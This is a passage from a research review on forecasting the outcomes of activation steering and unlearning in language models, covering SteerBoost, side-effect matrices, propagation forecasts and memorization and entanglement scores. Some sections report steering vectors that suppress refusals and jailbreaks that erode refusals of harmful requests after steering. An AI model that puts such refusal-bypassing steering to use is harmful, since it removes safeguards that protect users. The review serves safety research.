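The columns for length and α deserve more attention than the headline score, because a team knows both numbers without running the model. On familiar concepts, these two numbers alone sometimes predict success nearly as well as the full set, and for probe-based vectors on Llama they predict it better. Their scores fall sharply on new concepts, where adding information from the partial run raises the score by between 0.08 and 0.17. The activations therefore contain information about success that carries over to concepts outside the training set, although those concepts may not be very new, since the list contains both "exactly 3 bullet points" and "exactly 5 bullet points".

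A simpler predictor, a linear classifier that reads the steered activation at one token and one layer, generalized less well to new concepts than SteerBoost. With the best position chosen in hindsight, it was competitive with SteerBoost on familiar concepts but lost about 0.09 to 0.13 on new ones. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that a raw activation depends strongly on the concept, whereas SteerBoost's features describe how a push spreads through the model relative to the push's direction. Their ablation fits this explanation, since the geometric features alone matched or beat the full set in four of the six tests on new concepts.

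An earlier predictor is less informative about new behaviors. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts. They measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and whether steering brought that distribution closer to the one implied by the steering vector. A regression on these measures explained 47% or 54% of the variance in answer quality, depending on which of two language models graded the answers. But the regression used all 30 tokens of each answer, so it could replace the grader but still required generating the full answer.

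### How far to trust a forecast of success

SteerBoost correctly classified 87 to 93% of over-steered answers and 68 to 77% of under-steered ones, but it misclassified 20 to 37% of successful answers as under-steered. These figures combine familiar and new concepts, so the error rates on new concepts alone are probably higher.

A developer who wants to skip the full test needs to know the precision of a "success" forecast. Fan and colleagues do not report it, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The table shows a hypothetical set of 1,000 steered answers, with a success rate of 20% and equal numbers of the two kinds of failure. It uses values near the middle of the reported ranges for the share of each kind of failure that SteerBoost classifies correctly and the share of successes it misclassifies as under-steering. The split of the remaining errors is an assumption.

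| Actual outcome | Forecast: under-steered | Forecast: success | Forecast: over-steered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-steered | 288 | 100 | 12 | 400 |
| Success | 56 | 130 | 14 | 200 |
| Over-steered | 8 | 32 | 360 | 400 |

SteerBoost would predict success 262 times and be right 130 times, a precision of about 50%. The table implies a macro-F1 of 0.75, between the scores for difference-of-means vectors on familiar and on new concepts, so the assumptions are compatible with the published results. Precision would be 44% if three quarters of the failures were under-steered and 57% if three quarters were over-steered. For probe-based vectors on Qwen, where only 10.7% of answers succeed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 32%.

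If the modesty team skipped the full test whenever SteerBoost predicted success, about half of the untested answers would be failures. That is lower than the 80% failure rate from trusting every steered answer, but still far too high to justify release. SteerBoost's predictions of failure are more reliable, since only 70 of the 738 answers predicted to fail would have succeeded. A team could therefore use it much more safely to reject settings than to approve them.

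Precision would be higher at a well-chosen α, where more answers succeed. It also depends on how Fan and colleagues weighted errors in training. Because successes were rare, they gave errors on rare outcomes extra weight, which makes the trees predict success more readily. The predicted probabilities of success are therefore likely to be too high unless someone recalibrates them against observed frequencies.

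### Choosing a steering strength

Inflated probabilities do little harm if the team needs only a ranking, and Fan and colleagues use SteerBoost's rankings to find a good steering strength, α. For a given prompt and concept, the model writes a few tokens at every candidate strength, and SteerBoost ranks the strengths by their estimated chance of success. The model then tries the strengths in that order, writing a full answer at each, until a judge grades one a success or a fixed number of attempts is reached.

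With up to 20 attempts on difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search, using about 11% as many generated tokens. Much of the saving comes from stopping at the first success, so a fairer comparison is a plain search that tries strengths from weakest to strongest and also stops at the first success. SteerBoost needed about 40% as many tokens as that search. The results were only slightly worse on new concepts.

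The 98% is a share of the prompts on which at least one tested strength succeeds. If an exhaustive search succeeded on 70 of 100 prompts, the guided search would succeed on about 69, and the other 31 would still have no usable answer. SteerBoost reduces the number of direct tests, but a judge must still read the complete text to confirm each success. A team that wants one fixed strength for all users would have to check it on many more prompts.

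Grading can also take less compute. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a check that runs the finished output back through the model without steering, then uses the resulting activation's position along the difference-of-means line to tell whether the behavior appeared. On Gemma 2 9B, this separated successes from failures well for short-sighted choices, where the training examples had a high d′. For survival instinct, where d′ was low, the two groups overlapped. The check needs a finished output, so it replaces the grader but not the steered run.

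A strength that passes these tests in chat may be wrong once the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured the strength at which vectors that induce or bypass refusals reach half their effect, both in chat and in agent tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, this strength rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in agent tasks, while for Gemma 3 12B it fell to 62% of its chat value. Pinto also preregistered a rule for predicting the shift, but it failed on new cases.

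### Predicting the behavior itself, or declining to steer

A developer can predict what the model is about to do and choose among its possible continuations, instead of predicting whether a vector will work. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested this on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They cut responses off after each sentence, had the model finish the response ten times from each cut, and counted how often the behavior occurred. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request 70% of the time when its response began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to".

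They then trained linear probes to estimate these probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence. Across four models and six behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, the probes picked the more likely outcome 64 to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behavior is already visible, were much worse at predicting it during the reasoning. This matters for the flattery team because difference-of-means vectors usually come from finished answers. Such a vector may represent the features of flattering text better than the model's tendency to produce it.

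Kortukov and colleagues control the output without changing any activations. They have the model write several candidates for each next sentence and keep the one that their probe scores best. One test measured how often Qwen3 14B sided with users whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. The method reduced this from 69.8% of responses to 33.3%, with no responses lost to broken formatting. But each probe was trained on 100 prompts about the behavior it was predicting, so the results don't show whether the method works on new behaviors, only on new prompts.

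A developer can also let the method decide not to steer. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, do this for tasks with known correct answers. A linear probe with weights w estimates the model's error from its activations as w·h. If the estimate is at or below a threshold τ, the method leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it adds the smallest vector that brings the estimate down to τ:

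v = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

If ‖w‖ = 1, the estimated error is 0.9 and τ = 0.4, the method moves the activation by 0.5 in the direction opposite to w. The estimated error determines the steering strength, so nobody has to choose an α.

The developer picks τ by testing steering with K candidate thresholds on a separate set of N labeled examples. A candidate qualifies only if it raises accuracy by more than √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)), where δ is the accepted risk of mistaking chance for a real gain. If none qualifies, the method does not steer on that task. For K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the required gain is 8.7 percentage points with 500 examples and 2.8 points with 5,000, so the method misses many real but modest improvements when the calibration set is small.

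Hedström and colleagues report 60 results from six small models, five tasks and two ways of reading the answer. Accuracy improved in 24, fell very slightly in two and stayed the same in 34, as it does when the method abstains. On questions from a general knowledge test, only three of 24 results improved. Fixed-strength steering sometimes seriously hurt performance on the same tasks, so abstaining was often better.

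This caution has a drawback outside such tasks. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared the method with one that adapts the strength to each input. In most settings, the model lost more general knowledge under the cautious method for the same reduction in toxic text. The method's guarantee also depends on labeled examples of the task, which a team facing a new behavior does not have, and it covers only accuracy on that task. Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task could impair the model on unrelated ones, which their calibration does not measure.

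## Forecasting the side effects of steering before it is applied

Hedström and colleagues had good reason to warn that steering for one task could impair a model on others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods. Each intervention aimed only to suppress refusals (as an attacker would), reduce one of two kinds of hallucination, or reduce one of two kinds of social bias. The researchers then tested the steered models on 18 datasets, most of them unrelated to that aim.

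Reasoning barely changed, but social behaviors such as sycophancy got worse by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's answers to political questions up to 28% to the left and another's up to 25% to the right. These side effects occurred even though Siu and colleagues had already discarded settings that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions.

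The side effects also depended on how the vector was made and applied. Two methods were used to stop Llama 3.1 8B from inventing facts. One also made the model contradict supplied documents less often, while the other made it do so more often. A description of the vectors' purpose could not have predicted this difference, because both had the same purpose.

A test meant to catch a side effect can miss it. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Their training examples included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing those. This mostly worked on plain harmful requests, where the share of safe answers changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points across 20 combinations of model and method. But when they put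 jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, before the same kind of request, the share of safe answers fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, it dropped from 55% to between 25% and 36%.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happens because a jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one, so steering the model towards answering harmless questions also affects the disguised request.

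### A grid of 67 behaviors

Researchers need many measured side effects to forecast new ones or to check a forecast. Ong and colleagues measured them for 67 behaviors of an AI assistant, ranging from asking clarifying questions and documenting code to refusing borderline requests. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, they built a difference-of-means vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts. A behavior counted as a source only if its vector reliably changed that behavior, which left 52, 52 and 47 sources in the three models. All 67 behaviors served as targets, on which they measured the effects of each source's vector.

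One cell of the cross-effect matrix measures how steering thoroughness affects uncertainty disclosure, which is how openly the model admits doubt. To fill it in, Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of steering strengths at which the model still wrote fluent text, and picked five evenly spaced strengths from it, some negative and some positive. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts came from six sets, including coding tasks, messages from upset customers and borderline harmful requests, because a behavior can appear only where a prompt gives the model a chance to show it. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, graded each of the 1,920 answers for all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

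For each prompt, a straight line was fitted to the grades across the five strengths. The matrix entry M_ij is the average slope over all prompts when the model is steered with source i and graded on target j. Multiplying this slope by the width of the strength range gives the total change in the grade. For example, if the grade for uncertainty disclosure rises by 0.1 whenever the strength rises by 0.01, the slope is 10. Over a range from −0.02 to 0.02, the effect is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points.

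An effect counted as significant if the slopes differed clearly from zero after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Significant side effects appeared in 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen2.5 7B, or between 22 and 33 per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering, so a developer who goes from no steering to one end of the range would see about half of that. Some effects were much larger. Steering Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative, meaning its unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. In a small control, random vectors moved the grades by only about 0.007 points.

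The grades are a better record of how a judge model rates the answers than of how people would rate them. A second judge from another model family gave similar grades on the answers it re-graded, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers also rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's grades, but agreement with the judge reached the researchers' pass mark of 0.70 on only four of them.

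### One dominant pattern

Many of these effects are changes in how elaborate the answers are. Some vectors add examples, explanations and suggestions, while others make answers terser. This single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix.

Ong and colleagues also estimated how many patterns carry the matrix as a whole, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σσ_k²)² / Σσ_k⁴

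Here σ_k² is the variance that pattern k accounts for. The ratio would be 4 for four equally strong patterns and 1 for a single pattern with all the variance. They first put all targets on the same scale, so that a few very sensitive behaviors would not dominate, and obtained a ratio of 4.6 to 4.9, against 23 to 26 after shuffling the entries. The 64% comes from the raw matrix, where the ratio is about 2.3. This fits the 64%, because a pattern with that share of the variance keeps the ratio below 1/0.64², or about 2.4. With either version of the matrix, 67 behaviors give a forecaster far fewer than 67 independent tests.

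The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues removed the usual relation between answer length and grade, and differences in length explain at most 19% of the variance in the effects. A judge that gives long answers higher grades is therefore unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

Knowing that a vector makes answers more elaborate predicts only some of its side effects. About half of the significant effects are due more to other patterns than to this one. For four core safety behaviors in the two Gemma models, this dominant pattern accounts for a little over 40% of the squared effects, compared with roughly 70% across all behaviors. A team working on flattery could guess from a few sample answers that its vector makes the model terser. The team could then predict whether the model will give more or fewer examples, but would learn less about refusals.

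### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

Side effects often depend on which of two behaviors is steered, so the cosine between their vectors, which is the same in either order, can't fully predict them. Cosine is a common shortcut because if the flattery vector points in nearly the same direction as a deception vector, steering one behavior should also change the other. In Gemma 3 4B, however, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs, and nearly all of these held up when Ong and colleagues repeated the analysis on separate halves of the prompts. Any symmetric measure predicts the same sign in both directions, so it must get one of them wrong in every such pair.

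This sets a small minimum error for cosine. Each pair has two effects, so one wrong sign in 18 to 26% of pairs means 9 to 13% of the signs are wrong, and a symmetric measure could in principle still get about nine in ten right. Cosine's actual error is much larger than asymmetry alone would cause. Ong and colleagues fitted a line from cosine to the measured effects, leaving out one behavior at a time, and used it to predict that behavior's effects. The predictions explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of five modified versions of cosine reached 23%. It first rescales the activation space, because steering vectors tend to share a common direction that inflates their cosines. But it did worse than plain cosine on Qwen, and a developer can only find out which version suits a model by measuring the side effects.

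Developers sometimes check whether a new steering vector is safe only by measuring its overlap with the refusal direction. In this data, a vector's cosine with the refusal vector did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, so a low cosine is not evidence that the vector is safe.

Raj reached a similar result by steering each of the study's seven behaviors and measuring the other six with multiple-choice questions, at seven depths in each model, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Cosine had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect but only 0.04 with its size. Size depended heavily on the layer, averaging about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, although two vectors can have the same cosine at 42% as at another depth.

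Cosine is a better predictor when two behaviors have almost the same vector. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, a 2026 study of emotion in a speech model, built each emotion's vector twice, from different speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. Sadness was far from every other emotion. This distance from other emotions separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. But the persona study *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that even very similar traits can work against each other when a developer steers towards both.

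### The propagation forecast, step by step

Ong and colleagues estimate how one behavior's vector changes the model's later activations and how the other behavior shows up there, instead of comparing the two vectors. Their method has four steps.

1. The unsteered model writes between 1,288 and 2,039 answers. The researchers record its activations at the layer where they will steer and at a readout layer four or five layers later, and the judge grades every answer for all 67 behaviors.
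2. For each target behavior j, they fit a probe r_j, which estimates the behavior's grade from the activations at the readout layer.
3. They fit a propagation map W, a matrix that estimates the activations at the readout layer from those at the steering layer.
4. For a new steering vector v_i, they compute ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩, which is another way to write Wv_i · r_j. A positive score predicts that steering i will strengthen j, and a negative score that it will weaken it.

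The map turns the push αv_i into αWv_i at the readout layer, so the probe's estimate of the grade changes by α⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩. Since α is the same for all targets, we can rank them without it.

A source enters the formula through its steering vector and a target through its probe, so exchanging them can change the answer. Suppose A is thoroughness and B is uncertainty disclosure, with v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8), r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Let W be the identity, which means that the layers in between pass the activation on unchanged. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The forecasts are:

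| Steering vector | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| v_A = (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| v_B = (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Each vector strengthens its own behavior. Steering with A's vector also strengthens behavior B, but steering with B's vector weakens behavior A, because its effect on A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. A developer would have expected each vector to strengthen both behaviors, because the cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.6.

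The map can also change the sign of an effect, even though the two behaviors and their vectors stay the same. If the layers in between halve the second entry, Wv_B becomes (0.6, 0.4) and the effect of B on A becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

### Errors on held-out behaviors

Ong and colleagues correlated the predicted and measured effects across targets for each hidden source, and across sources for each hidden target. The table shows the range of average Spearman correlations over the three models.

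| Method | Information it needs | New source | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of written descriptions | Grading instructions | 0.07–0.10 | not tested |
| Cosine | Steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Rescaled cosine | Vectors, unsteered activations | 0.24–0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered, graded answers | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Propagation | Unsteered, graded answers | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
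| Average effect on the target (new source) or of the source (new target) | Measured matrix | 0.15–0.26 | 0.13–0.26 |
| Nearest-neighbor transfer | Measured matrix | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

Propagation beat plain cosine in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in five. It is still a weak forecast, since it correctly predicted which of two targets would have the higher signed effect only 58 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the quarter of pairs whose measured effects differed most, it was right 70 to 73% of the time.

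Two choices make these correlations higher than a developer should expect. The table covers only the 37 to 46 targets with a dependable probe, meaning one that ranks an answer with the behavior above an answer without it at least 76% of the time in most prompt sets. With all 67 targets, propagation scored between 0.16 and 0.30. Ong and colleagues also chose how strongly the fit shrinks the map's weights by testing which strength gave the best forecasts on the behaviors they had not hidden, which requires measured side effects. With a fixed strength, the correlations for new sources in the Gemma models fell from 0.35 and 0.39 to 0.27 and 0.33, while Qwen's stayed at 0.35.

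A safety team will care most about the sign of a side effect. Ong and colleagues tested the propagation forecast on the tenth of held-out effects it predicted to be largest. It got the sign right for 68, 78 and 71% of them in the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine was right for 66, 75 and 67% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was too small to rule out chance in any of the models. Propagation's advantage here is mainly that, unlike cosine, it can make predictions for the 15 to 20 behaviors in each model that have no working steering vector.

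The forecast is much better at predicting the direction of a large effect than at identifying which effects will be large. Among flagged effects that turned out to be in the largest tenth, it got the sign right 90 to 97% of the time. But the tenth of effects it flagged included only 18 to 23% of those large effects, about twice what random selection would catch. Flagging half of all effects would catch 62 to 69% of the large ones, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

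### Sensitive targets

The size of a side effect depends more on the behavior being measured than on the behavior the vector was built to steer. The measured behavior explained 34 to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behavior explained 5 to 15%. Some behaviors, such as initiative and giving examples, change with almost any vector.

This is why a simple rule found more of the largest effects than propagation did. Ong and colleagues picked the five targets with the largest average response to other vectors, and on average 2.1 to 2.7 of them were among the new vector's largest effects, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 of the five that propagation picked. A team could therefore choose what to test from a list of sensitive behaviors and use the forecast only to predict the sign of each effect. To make that list, the team would first need results from steering the model with a number of other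 vectors.

Without any such measurements, a team can still estimate how disruptive a vector will be overall. The length of Wv, the predicted size of the change at the readout layer, correlated with a vector's total side effects at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Part of this reflects steering strength, since Ong and colleagues used lower strengths for vectors that soon garbled the text. After they adjusted for strength, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically clear. Duan got comparable results for sparse-autoencoder features, where the regression's predictions of how many later features an intervention would disturb correlated with the measured counts at 0.38 to 0.63. A safety team usually needs to know which behaviors will change, and that seems harder to forecast than total disturbance.

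### Copying a neighbor, or just measuring

The best method in the table, nearest-neighbor transfer, uses no model of how steering works. For a new source, it finds the measured source whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the new one and copies its effects. For a new target, it copies the measurements of the target with the most similar probe. For example, if the flattery vector were closest to the measured empathy vector, the team would predict that it changes everything else the way the empathy vector did.

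For new sources, copying relies on the same cosines that forecast so poorly on their own. Using cosine directly assumes that a vector close to B's will strengthen B, whereas copying assumes only that similar vectors will affect other behaviors similarly, and it takes the sign and size of each effect from a measurement. Because so few patterns underlie the effects, a neighbor has a good chance of sharing the relevant ones. Adding the propagation forecast to the copied profile improved it a little further, for example from 0.52 to 0.55 for new sources in Gemma 3 12B.

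The full matrix requires about 128,000 graded answers per model, while the propagation forecast requires at most 2,039 unsteered ones. For a single new vector, however, a team can measure all 67 effects with 1,920 steered answers, about as many as the forecast needs. The forecast starts to reduce the number of answers needed with the second vector, because the team can reuse the map and the probes. The reduction becomes large for a team that wants to screen dozens of candidates.

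A smaller direct test is also a serious alternative to forecasting. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half, the average correlations between the two measurements of the same source were 0.52, 0.66 and 0.70. Each half requires 960 answers. The team would learn more about the full set of effects from either half than from the propagation forecast, and at least as much as from copying a neighbor.

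A matrix or forecast made for one version of a model may not hold for another. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5 9B towards one behavior did not produce a second behavior at any tested layer or strength until the researchers fine-tuned the model in a way that linked the two. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. A team that fine-tunes its model after measuring side effects would have to check them again.

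### Probes as the weak point

Errors in the propagation forecast can come from the map or the probes. To separate these errors, Ong and colleagues steered the model, measured the change in its activations at the readout layer, and gave the probes that measurement instead of the map's estimate. The correlations for new sources were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, little better overall than the forecast's 0.35, 0.39 and 0.35. They attribute at least 79% of the shortfall from the noise limit in the Gemma models, and all of it in Qwen, to the probes.

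The activations do contain the missing information. Refitting the readouts to the measured effects of other sources raised the correlations for new sources to between 0.65 and 0.70. The original probes were trained only on ordinary text, so they may respond partly to traits that usually accompany a behavior. That would cause errors only when a steering vector changes one without the other. Steering can also produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

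Refitting requires steered, graded answers, so it loses the method's main advantage, forecasting side effects without steering first. It could still suit a team that has measured a few dozen vectors and expects to make many more.

Evidence for safety behaviors is limited. In the two models for which Ong and colleagues report the comparison, the forecast did better than the target average on four core safety behaviors, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.23 against 0.04 and 0.10, but each correlation rests on only four points. On a wider set of ten behaviors, the average did better, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.18 against 0.11 and 0.07. The flattery team would also have difficulty with deception, because a probe needs graded examples of the behavior in unsteered answers, and a model that rarely reports unfinished work as done will supply very few.

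## Predicting which knowledge unlearning will remove, and whether it will stay removed

Unlike steering, unlearning is meant to last, so a forecast about it also has to cover what happens later. Suppose a team wants a model to lose its knowledge of how to carry out cyberattacks. The team wants to predict whether the model will stop answering the test questions, whether it will also lose attack techniques the test doesn't cover, whether it will keep ordinary knowledge of computer networks, and whether the removed knowledge will stay gone if someone trains the model further.

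Success on the test questions does not guarantee either of the other two outcomes. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing knowledge in one language does not necessarily remove it in others, and that removing one fact from a chain of linked facts often leaves the others intact. *DUSK* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which almost all the methods tested also damaged knowledge that appeared in both the texts to forget and the texts to keep.

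### Averages that hide untouched areas

Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, studied the unlearning of cyberattack knowledge area by area. They had GPT-4o write about 34,000 questions and seven doctoral students check them, then sorted the questions into 13 areas from a public catalogue of attack techniques. The areas include reconnaissance (finding out about a target) and collection (gathering data from a system after a break-in). They then applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

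Some questions need knowledge from several areas, so a wrong answer doesn't show which area is missing. Lang and colleagues solved this with cognitive diagnosis, a method that schools use to estimate a pupil's mastery of separate skills. They treated the model at each stage of unlearning as a pupil and fitted

P(correct) = σ(f((θ − β) ∘ q))

Here θ lists the model's mastery of each area, and β lists the question's difficulty in each. The list q has a 1 for every area the question needs and a 0 for the rest, so multiplying by q drops the irrelevant areas. The function f is fitted to the answers and rises with mastery, and σ turns its result into a probability.

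One method cut Llama's accuracy from 61.96% to 16.81%, but the model remained proficient in collection. Another cut accuracy to 50.10% and left knowledge of reconnaissance largely intact. Two more methods ended with nearly the same accuracy, 56.27% and 57.39%. One of them had mainly removed knowledge of how attackers acquire resources, while the other had weakened several areas.

A low average can hide an area that unlearning left untouched. If all 13 areas had equally many questions, twelve areas at 13% and one untouched area at 62% would average 16.8%. The model's score of 16.81% is also below the 25% or so that a model without the knowledge would get by guessing, so unlearning may have disrupted how the model answers as well as what it can answer.

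Averaged over all areas, the mastery estimates correlated with plain accuracy at 0.93, so the average adds little to what accuracy already shows. The estimates are useful because they separate results by area, and a forecast of only the average would miss the same failures that the average misses.

### How strongly the model has memorized an item

A forecaster could start with the item to be removed. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use an established definition of memorization:

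mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f trained on D without i]

A is the training procedure, D is the dataset, and f is a model that A produces. Item i consists of an input xᵢ and its correct answer yᵢ. An item's memorization score is how much more often models get it right when it was in their training data than when it was not. If models trained with an invented author's birthday get it right 95% of the time, and models trained without it get it right 1% of the time, the score is 0.94. For a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France, the score is close to 0 because thousands of other sentences state the same fact.

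Zhao and colleagues tested whether memorization predicts how well unlearning works in image classifiers. They used unlearning methods to remove the 3,000 least memorized images, the 3,000 most memorized or 3,000 in between, and compared each resulting model with one retrained without those images. For most methods, the two models matched best when the removed images were the least memorized and worst when they were the most memorized. The order was reversed for two methods that retrain the model on wrong labels.

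"Easy" here means that the model can easily be made similar to one retrained without the item, which is the strict sense of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues defend. After unlearning with several of the methods, models still classified the least memorized images correctly, because the remaining images were enough to work out the label. A team that wants the model to stop answering would therefore consider these images hard to unlearn.

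This also explains why *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) seems to find the opposite in language models. The researchers trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others, and then made the models unlearn facts from either group. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when prompted to complete a biography instead, the model was still about 20 percentage points more accurate on the biographies that had appeared more often.

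The same pattern held for real facts, such as capitals and book authors, in a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. Frequent facts were harder to remove than rare ones. Even where the model stopped answering questions about frequent facts, its performance on true-or-false questions about them did not drop below 99%. By the formula, each copy of a frequent fact has a low memorization score, because the model would still learn the fact from the other copies.

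A developer that has the training data can easily look up an item's frequency. Computing its memorization score takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many models with and without the item. Zhao and colleagues found that a substitute for the score, based on the model's confidence during training, gave similar results for images.

### Entanglement with knowledge to be kept

The second predictor concerns what else the model may lose. Zhao and colleagues measure how closely a model's internal representations of the items to forget mix with those of the items to keep:

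ES = (V_R + V_S) / (½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²])

μ_R is the mean of the kept items, and V_R is their average squared distance from it. μ_S and V_S are the same quantities for the items to forget, and μ is the mean of all items. If the kept items lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the items to forget lie at 4 and 6, the entanglement score is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Moving the items to forget to 2 and 4 makes the groups touch and raises the score to (1 + 1)/1 = 2. On images, every unlearning method tested did worse when entanglement was higher.

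*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether entanglement causes unlearning to damage other knowledge. The researchers trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, varying how strongly training separated biology from everything else. They then made each model unlearn biology to the same degree. With two of the three unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one. With the third, they lost about three quarters as much, but that difference was within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed more than entanglement, but differences in the data or the unlearning method can't explain the result.

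Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, turned this idea into a forecast and measured its error. They built 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages from ten topics and unlearned each set separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three methods. They measured damage by perplexity, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the words of a text. The quantity to predict was

ρ = log(PPL_e after / PPL_e before) / log(PPL_f after / PPL_f before)

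where f is the set to forget and e a set on which the team wants to know the damage. A value of 0 means no damage to e, and 1 means as much as to f. With one method on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on average for the forgotten passages and 2.4-fold for other topics, which gives a ratio of about 0.54.

The forecast used only properties of the two sets of text, such as their length, vocabulary and distance in meaning. Su and colleagues fitted three kinds of regression on nine topics and tested them on the tenth. The best regression explained between 58% and 89% of the variance, depending on the model and the unlearning method. But a developer would have to choose a regression before seeing the results, and the worst explained only 26% in one of the six settings. The distance between the two sets was the strongest single predictor. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) similarly found that the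 kept items closest to the forgotten ones degraded most.

These figures look much better than those for the side effects of steering, but each forecast was based on 90 earlier unlearning runs on the same model with the same method. It is also unclear how well the forecasts rank cases. For Llama, Su and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.54 to 0.59 in one analysis, but 0.86 or higher in another for one of the same methods under the same test procedure.

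Perplexity also only loosely indicates what a model can still answer. On multiple-choice questions about the forgotten passages, Llama's accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 52.1%, although perplexity had risen about fivefold. So the forecast may be right about perplexity but give the team little information about whether the model will answer.

Entanglement among the facts being forgotten is related to which ones survive, but the direction depends on the unlearning method, so a rule drawn from one method can give the wrong prediction for another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly facts within a topic, such as the Harry Potter books, were connected. Better-connected facts were more likely to survive one unlearning method, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33, but less likely to survive another, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25.

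### The circuit-guided difficulty score

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look for difficulty in how the model computes an answer. They treat the model as a network of components joined by edges, each of which passes values from one component to a later one. The circuit for an item consists of the edges that matter most to the model's answer. For an edge from component u to component v, they estimate its importance as

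importance = Δa_u × average of ∂m/∂a_v

Δa_u is the change in u's activation when the original input is replaced with an altered one, or when the activation is set to zero. The second factor is how much the output measure m, such as the probability of the correct answer, changes per unit change in v's activation. This factor is averaged over several steps between the original and the altered input, because a single step can miss edges whose effect isn't linear.

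They then need one circuit to represent easy items and another to represent hard ones. To find these circuits, they run unlearning and search for a small group of items on which the model's error becomes large, and another on which it stays small. They repeat this with five random seeds, keep the items selected every time, and extract one circuit from each group.

Finally, they write each circuit as a list of ones and zeros, one entry per possible edge, and compare an item's list with those of the two reference circuits. If s_E is its similarity to the easy circuit and s_H its similarity to the hard one, the score is

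CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

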